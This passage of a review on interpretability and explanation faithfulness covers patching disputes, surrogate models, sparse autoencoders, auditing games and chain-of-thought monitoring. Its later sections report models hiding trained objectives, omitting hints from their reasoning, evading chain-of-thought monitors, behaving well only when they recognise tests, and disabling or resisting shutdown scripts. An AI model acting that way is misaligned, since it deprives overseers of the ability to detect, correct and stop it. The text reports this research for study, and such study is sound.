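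They found a similar gap in somewhat larger networks that they trained on functions in the programming language Java. Simplified versions matched these networks better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest when they simplified a single attention head that helps to repeat earlier words. On such words, the simplified version agreed with the original network 75 per cent of the time in Java and as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. However, they found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java.

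Friedman and colleagues knew exactly what they had removed, but testing on familiar data did not show where the removal would matter. They suggest that building the simplified model from more varied data might help, though some features that vary too little to survive simplification are still essential on unfamiliar inputs. They studied only small networks and simplified one component at a time, so the gaps could be smaller or larger in other settings.

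### When a patch creates a new route

Experiments inside a network can mislead too. Activation patching usually replaces a component's whole activation, but a more selective version replaces only the activation's value along one direction, a weighted combination of neurons. If the output changes as expected, the direction seems to carry the information being studied. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that this can be an illusion.

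Their toy network takes a number *x* and returns it. It has three hidden units, *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*, and its output is 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + *h*₃. The activations are (1, 0, 1) when *x* is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when *x* is 5. Suppose a researcher chooses the direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. She runs the network on 1 but patches in the value along this direction from the run on 5. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

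Her patch switches on a route that the network doesn't use, since *h*₁ never affects the output and *h*₂ is zero on every input. But because the patch works perfectly, she might wrongly conclude that the network carries *x* along this direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such results as facts about how a network spreads information across its neurons. They also criticise Makelov and colleagues' test, which patches only the part of a direction that can affect the output. If this has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction, the test classes the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply the test to *h*₃, which everyone agrees carries *x*, and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject a correct explanation.

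That figure depends on whether the part of the direction that can affect the output is rescaled to length 1. This part is shorter than the original direction, and Wu and colleagues don't rescale it, although their own definition of a patch requires this. They say that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale it, and that this makes the supposed illusion larger. The claim about the larger illusion seems to be mistaken, because the rescaled patch gives exactly 5. But rescaling also gives 5 for the direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₂, so in this network both directions pass the rescaled test, and it can't be used to distinguish a good direction from a bad one.

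The two teams also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that records the order of the names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they patched the directions they found in MLP layers, the model's answer changed as intended at most 4.2 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as a failure to find anything, and compare it with about 85 per cent in their own study of another model. Makelov and colleagues instead judged the patches by how much they reduced the gap between the two names' scores, which can shrink a lot without changing the answer.

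Specifying what the explanation is for resolves part of the dispute. Someone who only wants to control the toy network's output can patch either direction. Someone who wants to know how the unaltered network works would be wrong to choose the combination of *h*₁ and *h*₂, and could discover the mistake by checking whether *h*₂ is ever active.

### Close to the network, further from the world

People sometimes use a surrogate to learn about the world rather than about the network. Sullivan treats these as separate questions, and *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows what can happen when someone confuses them. Eshbaugh trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. He scored each model by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

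| Model | *R*² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear model trained to imitate the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate was fairly faithful to the network, with an *R*² of 0.92 on the network's own predictions. Yet it predicted costs less well than an ordinary linear model built without the network. The surrogate missed most of what gave the network its advantage.

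The gap between the two linear models is surprisingly large. If both were the best possible fits and all the scores came from the same data, adding a linear correction to the network could raise its *R*² from 0.87 to 0.98. That large an improvement seems unlikely, so some of the gap may come from details of training or scoring.

A second experiment shows the same problem without this difficulty. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only districts in the middle 80 per cent of incomes. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in these districts, but more accurately in the richest tenth. This reversal was not visible in the surrogate's fidelity to the network, which was about the same in both groups (*R*² of about 0.65).

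### When several circuits fit

Even when an explanation passes every test, other explanations may pass too. Statisticians call something identifiable if the evidence and their assumptions leave only one possibility. Méloux and colleagues (2025) investigated whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could examine every candidate explanation, which nobody could do for a large model. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

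A hallway light with two switches shows how this can happen. The light should come on when exactly one switch is up. Let *a* and *b* be 1 for up and 0 for down, and suppose the network has four hidden units:

- *p* = max(0, *a* − *b*)
- *q* = max(0, *b* − *a*)
- *r* = *a* + *b*
- *t* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

The output is *p* + *q* + *r* − 2*t*, and the light comes on if this is at least 1.

| Switches up | *p* + *q* | *r* − 2*t* | Output |
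|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher could keep only *p* and *q* and conclude that the network checks whether the switches differ. Another could keep only *r* and *t* and conclude that it counts the switches and cancels the result if both are up. Both circuits are the same size and always control the light correctly, so researchers can't use accuracy or brevity to choose between them.

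Pluralists should expect some cases to have several good explanations. The applicant whose loan score was 10 could have reached 20 by paying off €5,000 of debt or by earning €10,000 more. These explanations are compatible, and she is better off knowing both. The accounts of the light are also compatible, as long as each researcher claims to have found only part of the mechanism. A researcher who claims to have found all of it will make false predictions. For instance, if only the first switch is up and someone disables *p*, the light goes off in the circuit of *p* and *q* but stays on in the real network.

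Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only need to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation. That is reasonable if all the candidate explanations agree about the situations those people care about, but someone who has found only one candidate can't know whether the others agree with it.

### Two accounts of the same shuffles

Separate research teams produced the two conflicting explanations of networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such group is the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Given any two shuffles, the network must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other.

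Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that such a network turns each shuffle into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that it sorts shuffles into sets called cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that move the top card to third place. If one shuffle moves the top card to third place and the next moves the third card to the bottom, the result moves the top card to the bottom. Enough facts like this determine the combined shuffle. Both teams supported their accounts with experiments on the networks' internal parts.

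Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) (a different team from the one that answered Makelov) found structure that neither account had described and used it to partly reconcile the two. They then turned their explanation into a compact proof. For 45 per cent of the networks they trained on shuffles of five items, the proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy and was about three times faster than running every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This suggests that the earlier accounts were incomplete, not that the choice between them was a matter of taste. The new account may be incomplete too, since the proof did less well on more than half of the networks.

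### Explanations that faithfulness tests miss

Ruling out bad explanations requires reliable tests of faithfulness, and studies of graph neural networks show that these are hard to design. These networks take a graph as input, such as the atoms of a molecule and the bonds between them, and an explanation usually picks out the part of the graph that led to the prediction. Researchers test whether that part is sufficient by changing the rest of the graph, which should not affect the prediction. They test whether it is necessary by changing the part itself, which should alter the prediction.

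*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves that two scores of this kind can differ as much as the scale allows, depending on which changes the researcher makes. In one experiment with two systems, GSAT scored 78 for sufficiency and LECI scored 81. With a different set of changes, GSAT scored 84 and LECI scored 82. The differences between the systems are about the same size as the variation between training runs, so the proof is better evidence than the change in ranking.

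Some scores also fail to penalise irrelevant material. One popular measure of necessity deletes each connection in the explanation with a fixed probability, so the chance of deleting an important connection is the same however many unimportant ones surround it. When an explanation grew from the top 30 per cent of connections to the top 90 per cent, its score on this measure rose only from 18 to 21. On Azzolin and colleagues' alternative, which deletes a fixed number of connections, its score fell from 54 to 34.

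*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies graph neural networks that are meant to explain their own predictions. One part of the network selects a piece of the graph, and another predicts the answer from that piece. The first part can signal the answer through its choice of piece, as the selector can in Jacovi and Goldberg's text models.

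In one task, networks classified graphs by whether they contained more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contained one green node and one violet node. After ordinary training, some networks were at least 98 per cent accurate but gave the green or violet node as their explanation. Neither node could be the reason for the answer, because every graph contained both. On other tasks, some networks picked out the background of a handwritten digit, or the punctuation and minor words in a sentence they were classifying by sentiment.

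The next table shows the percentage of explanations that three sufficiency tests rejected for four of these networks. Many of the explanations were irrelevant to the task, so a good test should reject a large share.

| Network and task | Accuracy | Remove everything else | Delete random connections | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR, coloured nodes | 98.0% | 27.7% | 30.3% | 70.2% |
| SMGNN, coloured nodes | 98.9% | 54.1% | 77.6% | 86.8% |
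| SMGNN, digits | 86.8% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| DIR, sentences | 82.5% | 37.8% | 14.4% | 49.5% |

The older tests miss bad explanations because each makes only one kind of change. Deleting connections doesn't change how many nodes are red or blue. Removing everything except a green node leaves no red or blue nodes, so a network that predicted "not more blue" can still make the same prediction. The new test keeps the explanation, adds back various parts of the rest of the graph, and checks whether any combination changes the prediction.

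This test has weaknesses too. It can reject a faithful explanation if the partial graphs differ too much from the training data, and it can't detect irrelevant material in an explanation that also contains everything relevant. When GSAT classified sentences by sentiment, none of the three tests rejected any of its explanations, because each explanation was the entire sentence.

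## Do more faithful explanations work better in practice?

GSAT's whole-sentence explanations passed every test of sufficiency, but they would hardly help anyone predict or correct the network. Only experiments can show whether more faithful explanations are usually more useful. The ideal experiment would give similar people explanations that differ only in how well they match the network. Most studies instead compare whole methods, which also differ in format, length and the information they start from.

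### Heat maps and the people who use them

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. They recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed their checks. Each person studied 15 images in three batches of five, along with the network's answers. After each batch, the person predicted the network's answers to seven new images without heat maps, because a heat map might give away the answer without helping anyone understand the network.

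They used three tasks, each based on a practical reason for wanting an explanation:

- **Finding a bias:** a network told huskies from wolves by the background, like the system in the LIME example.
- **Learning a strategy:** a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape.
- **Understanding mistakes:** a network classified photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, and had got half of them wrong.

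Some people trained with heat maps from one of six methods, and others trained with none. A control group saw maps that marked the most eye-catching parts of each image and did not depend on the network. Colin and colleagues measured a method's usefulness by dividing the accuracy of people who trained with it by the accuracy of people who trained without heat maps. A score of 1 means the method made no difference to accuracy.

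| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

By the end of the husky task, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted the network's answers correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for people who had seen no heat maps. Three methods clearly helped with the huskies and three with the leaves, but only SmoothGrad clearly helped with both, and no method helped with the foxes.

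To measure faithfulness, Colin and colleagues removed the pixels that a heat map marked as most important and recorded how far the network's score fell. A large fall suggests that the network relied on those pixels. This measure predicted usefulness poorly. Some of the least useful methods for the huskies and leaves were among the most faithful, and low faithfulness didn't explain why every method failed on the foxes.

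The visual similarity of the highlighted regions in the two categories was a better predictor. A heat map can show that a fox's ears mattered, but not whether it was their shape, size or colour. If the highlighted ears look much alike in both kinds of fox, the viewer learns little about how the network tells the two kinds apart.

These results are better evidence against a popular score than against faithfulness itself. The score depends on what replaces the removed pixels, just as the alarm network's average output depended on what replaced *h*₂. The six methods also differ in how complicated their heat maps look, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

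Similar comparisons have failed to find a clear connection. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite two in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between faithfulness scores and how well people performed together with an AI system. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of heat map by users' ratings, tests of understanding and faithfulness scores, and found that which heat map came out best depended on the type of evaluation. But both studies compared whole methods too.

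### Changing only the faithfulness

Baer and colleagues' own experiment came much closer to the ideal. They showed 200 people a series of wavy lines and asked them to predict how an AI system would classify each one, though no such system existed. Baer and colleagues drew each line at random, then added a peak for class A or a valley for class B at a random place. Each random line already had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed a heat map to find the added one.

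In the most faithful condition, the heat map highlighted the right region. In the other conditions, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted region sideways until only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped with the right one. The heat maps otherwise looked the same. Each person practised on 20 lines, learning the correct class after each prediction, and then classified 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

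| Overlap with the right region | Average accuracy | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

When nothing else changed, a large loss of faithfulness made the explanations less useful, but the effect of a small loss is less certain. Accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower at 85 per cent overlap than at 100 per cent, but the margin of error ranged from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

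Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold, because people's accuracy hardly fell when overlap dropped from 70 to 55 per cent. But at 70 per cent overlap, people were already only about four points better than guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The small drop may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task more than people's tolerance of unfaithful explanations.

Faithfulness alone was also not enough. With perfect heat maps, only 23 of the 51 people classified at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly. The heat map showed them where to look, but they still had to discover that peaks meant one class and valleys the other. Only 12 of the 23 successful people could state this rule. Nine described a different pattern and two described none, although some of these 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words.

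People's own ratings were a poor guide to how well they performed. At 55 per cent overlap, 37 per cent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although that group barely did better than guessing. With perfect heat maps, 59 per cent agreed.

We can learn less from the experiment about real networks, which seldom follow one simple rule and are sometimes wrong about the world. Still, other work supports the main result. Baer and colleagues describe a study in which Morrison and colleagues gave people deliberately wrong or misleading explanations while an AI system helped them identify birds. These explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts.

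### Explanations in a model's own words

To test a language model's written explanations of its own answers by forward simulation, researchers ask a reader to predict the model's answer to a related question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares predictions made with and without the explanation in seven subject areas, and concludes that self-explanations help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tests whether explanations improve predictions, using a two-phase test with both people and language models as readers.

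The two papers use much the same test for different purposes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats better predictions of a model's behavior as a sign of faithfulness, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses them to measure usefulness. A single score used to measure both can't show whether more faithful explanations are more useful.

Using language models as readers makes such studies cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these readers can make predictions without using the explanations. For example, a reader trained on similar text might predict the right answer because it would have given the same answer itself. Testing the reader without the explanation helps reveal this, because a reader that ignores explanations should do equally well with or without them.

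### Features compared with simple probes

Engineers can use a model's activations without understanding them. For example, a linear probe classifies an input using a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights learned from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a few active features, and people can often tell what a feature responds to. A classifier built from a few features should therefore be easier to check than a probe. If the features match the concepts the model uses, the classifier might also cope better with unfamiliar inputs.

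Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in 2025 by trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, a language model. They used 4,046 requests for training and 3,850 requests of unfamiliar kinds as a harder test. Some harmful requests looked innocent, and some harmless ones looked harmful.

Given one harmful and one harmless request of an unfamiliar kind, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that used only one feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, a classifier did well on familiar requests but noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, where Smith and colleagues had expected it to do better. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

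This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness either. A probe isn't an explanation, so its success mainly shows that this task didn't require an explanation. Smith and colleagues also could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed the model's concepts or whether harmful intent isn't a combination of a few concepts.

In a more informative test, they trained the same kind of linear probe on the model's real activations and on the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, so any difference in performance came from what the reconstruction had lost. With the reconstruction, the probe's score was about 0.002 lower on familiar requests and about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. In this case, the less faithful version was also less useful, but tests on familiar data would have missed most of the loss, as they did with Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks.

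The features were more useful for finding a fault in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples included questions. Smith and colleagues then removed such differences so that the linear probe could no longer rely on them, which means its good results are partly due to the autoencoder. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could reveal similar faults.

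*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, which researchers often use to judge them, may be a poor guide to their performance on practical tasks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tested four leading types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features, gives a possible reason. Three types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, though their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

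A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right parts. Its features may do badly on a practical task because they aren't very faithful, so these failures are weak evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviour

An engineer can train a probe only if she has examples of what she wants to detect. An auditor looking for an unknown danger usually has none, so an explanation of the model might be more valuable to her.

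*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditors with a game. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models (the models that score another model's answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of its training data.

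Several teams discovered the objective and the specific biases the model exploited. Their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

The game shows that auditors can find a hidden objective, but it's weak evidence about faithful explanations. A team's success with several methods combined doesn't show how well each would have worked alone, and one team's failure might have had other causes. The training data can also suggest what a model has learned to do without showing how it does it, just as McCoy and colleagues predicted GPT-4's counting errors without examining any activations.

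Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools more systematically in *AuditBench*. They gave each language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They combined two methods of instilling each behaviour with two methods of teaching the model to conceal it, producing 56 models. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

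The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools had another language model write many varied prompts, and showed the agent the audited model's responses. Three such tools raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent without giving the agent any information about the model's activations.

Tools that read or changed activations were less effective. Five of them raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training in concealment. They made almost no difference on similar models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. A tool that altered activations to make the model more honest reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

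Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more capable auditor might therefore get better results from the same tools.

In these tests, seeing more of a model's behaviour was more useful than knowing more about its internals. But the tools also differed in how much they showed the agent and how readable their output was, so their success rates don't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

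### Putting activations into words

One tool in *AuditBench*, the activation oracle, tries to make activations readable by describing them in plain language. Sheshadri and colleagues, who took the oracle from Karvonen and colleagues (2026), gave the audited model 50 general prompts and asked the oracle about the model's activations five times for each token. The agent did better with the oracle than with conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, which made the oracle one of the two strongest tools that used activations.

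This result doesn't show how often the oracle's descriptions are wrong, because a good auditor may succeed by ignoring false descriptions and a poor one may fail despite true ones. False descriptions may be hard to spot if they are as fluent as the true ones, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator. Asking the oracle five times can reveal inconsistent answers, but the oracle could make the same mistake every time.

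The models in *AuditBench* would allow a partial check, because researchers know which behaviour each one has. They could count how often the oracle mentioned the right behaviour and how often a wrong one. But they would not know whether the oracle's other statements were true. To test those, they could change the activation in a way that should change the description, then see whether the description and the model's behaviour changed together.

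### Hints that models don't mention

Many people treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation of its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and estimated that about a quarter of them also regarded it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did.

In a common test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favours one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 per cent of the hints it had used, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent.

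Young tried similar hints on 12 models with publicly available weights. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in a written hint. Another language model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' test. Young suggests that the rates may differ because his hints were more obvious, the model had changed, or his judge used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint.

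Acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5 per cent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Coincidence might partly explain the lower figure, which is based on only 650 switches in nearly 6,000 runs. When Young only reordered the options, models switched to the chosen answer 186 times. If chance caused as many of the 650 switches, it would account for over 40 per cent of those in which the model didn't acknowledge the hint.

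The results also depend on how researchers classify the responses. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied different classifiers to the same responses. One began by searching for telltale phrases and accepted any mention of the hint, while another, the judge, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For hints about a professor's opinion, the measured faithfulness rate was 97.3 per cent by the first method and 53.9 per cent by the second. One model ranked first by one method and seventh by the other. Young concludes that figures from studies using different classifiers are not meaningfully comparable.

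A customer who reads only a model's final answer learns much less than a company that also monitors the chain of thought. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can omit a hint without being unfaithful. It argues that the usual test wrongly assumes a model's internal computation can be cleanly turned into a step-by-step account. But these hints changed the answer, so they are difference-makers, and an explanation that omits them is seriously incomplete even by Strevens's standard.

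### Useful text that isn't fully faithful

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can still help people monitor a model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares the text to a scratchpad rather than a report. If a model needs to write things down to carry out a complicated plan, some sign of the plan should appear in the text, whether or not the model describes it honestly.

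METR tested this with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, as follows:

1. It chose mathematics questions that a model had got wrong in ten out of ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, and there were no options to choose from, so the model was very unlikely to guess correctly.
2. It gave the model a clue to the answer. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles that the model could solve only by writing out its reasoning.
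3. If the model now got the question right, METR concluded that it had used the clue.
4. A judge, which was another language model, checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the clue or showed the main steps in working it out.
5. A detector, also a language model, read the question and the chain of thought but not the clue, and decided whether the model had used one.

Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". A model might write that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This chain of thought isn't strictly faithful, because it gives a false source for the calculation. But it includes the calculation, so METR calls it faithful in a relaxed sense.

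Models were often unfaithful by the strict standard, even with difficult clues, but almost never by the relaxed standard when they needed to write out their reasoning. METR examined 21,272 such runs and found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked the clue out.

The detector recognised 99.3 per cent of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and about 99 per cent even for the simplest clues, which models often used without mentioning them. It presumably succeeded because a hard problem normally takes a lot of work. If the right number suddenly appears without that work, a reader can suspect a clue without knowing what it was.

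For this task, a text could therefore be very useful without being strictly faithful. But the experiment doesn't isolate faithfulness, because harder clues also made the models write down more of their reasoning. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and selected clues the models used reliably. METR assumed that using a clue resembles more dangerous behaviour, such as planning sabotage.

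False alarms would be a larger problem in practice than in the experiment. The detector wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the runs in which a model had received no clue. If only 10 out of 10,000 runs involved a clue, it would probably catch all 10 but also flag about 380 runs without one. People would then need another way to decide which of the roughly 390 flagged runs to investigate.

### When models need the text less

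METR's argument depends on models needing to write out their reasoning, so its results may not apply to more capable models that can do more without writing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect its behaviour from its chain of thought. Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over “unchecked alien intelligence”* quotes Astra's model card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

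OpenAI notes that its evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. In its wider evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. This would fit METR's argument, but one model may need written reasoning for a task that the next can do without it.

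Astra's chain of thought became less useful to people who monitor it, but that doesn't show it became less faithful. OpenAI measured how well monitors could detect certain behaviour, not how closely the text matched the model's internal steps. The two models also differ in many other ways.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which information passes through the same layers repeatedly. Several AI safety experts told the magazine they were alarmed because they feared that other companies would adopt the design and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Their alarm was not necessarily about Astra itself having become harder to monitor. METR's detector would be of little use on a model with no readable reasoning, because it used only the written text.

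## Should research aim at full understanding or at particular tasks?

Researchers disagree about how complete explanations of a model's internal workings should be. People will depend more on these explanations if models stop writing out readable reasoning. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead work on particular problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it urged other researchers to do the same.

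### Why the team changed course

The team had been disappointed by its own and others' progress towards full understanding. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away. Networks often compensate when a researcher ablates a component, as GPT-2 small's backup heads did, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models had also begun to write long chains of thought and use tools, so a single answer could depend on many steps. Networks designed to be easy to interpret were still too expensive to train at the scale of the leading models.

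Meanwhile, models had begun to do things that seemed urgent to explain. Google DeepMind's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0 per cent of Anthropic's existing safety tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took one prompt that suggested a test and one that didn't, and calculated the difference between the model's activations on the two, called a steering vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

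Lindsey's team understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the single pair of prompts. Nanda's team mentions another possible explanation for the result, but doubts it. The steering vector might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, and so caused some of what it seemed to reveal.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal researchers can't yet test directly. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, a proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Google DeepMind considers a proxy good if success on it would convince researchers that they had made progress towards the real goal. Reducing an autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't meet this criterion, because nobody knew how small the error had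 to be or what a smaller one would allow people to do.

A good proxy can become a bad one when researchers try too hard to improve their scores on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a lie detector that only responds when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but miss real deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a 2026 review that broadly supports the team's new approach, finds this risk throughout the approach. The team recommends testing methods on different data and replacing any proxy that no longer tracks the goal. That is sensible, but researchers may not notice when a proxy stops tracking the goal if the goal concerns models that don't exist yet.

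The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. It did this when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems was more important than allowing the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not go on to examine its activations. Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

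Researchers can still follow their curiosity under this approach. Google DeepMind suggests that they start with a setting that resembles important aspects of future systems and explore it freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. They should then look for a proxy task that confirms what they think they have found. Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention may be enough. If they can't find a task, they should usually move on.

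Lindsey's team explores until it understands something, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The Sonnet experiment began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. So the best example of pragmatic interpretability came from a less disciplined process than the one Nanda's team recommends. Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

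### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments on Google DeepMind's post that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. If they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years, they might have studied something else.

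Rohin Shah, whom Nanda's team thanks for shaping its views, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious work. Ngo clarified that he doesn't think humanity is doomed without a deep theory of intelligence, but he thinks engineering without one relies on luck. He wants more research that would let people know in advance whether a safety method will work. Nanda's team concedes that undirected exploration may produce the most valuable insights, and it wants some researchers to pursue it. It thinks too many already do, but is unsure whether too many are working on complete reverse-engineering in particular.

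*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered the post with the story of Galileo's telescope. Venice's senators valued it for spotting distant ships. Galileo had no practical reason to point it at the sky, but he did, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter. A reader objected that this wasn't idle curiosity, since Galileo had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the story. The revised version supports letting a deep question guide research rather than following whatever seems interesting. The story is also a single success, and curious astronomers who found nothing are mostly forgotten.

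Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* offers more recent examples. One is the discovery of induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. This discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. These are real benefits of trying to understand networks, but they improved AI systems' performance without making the systems easier to check for danger.

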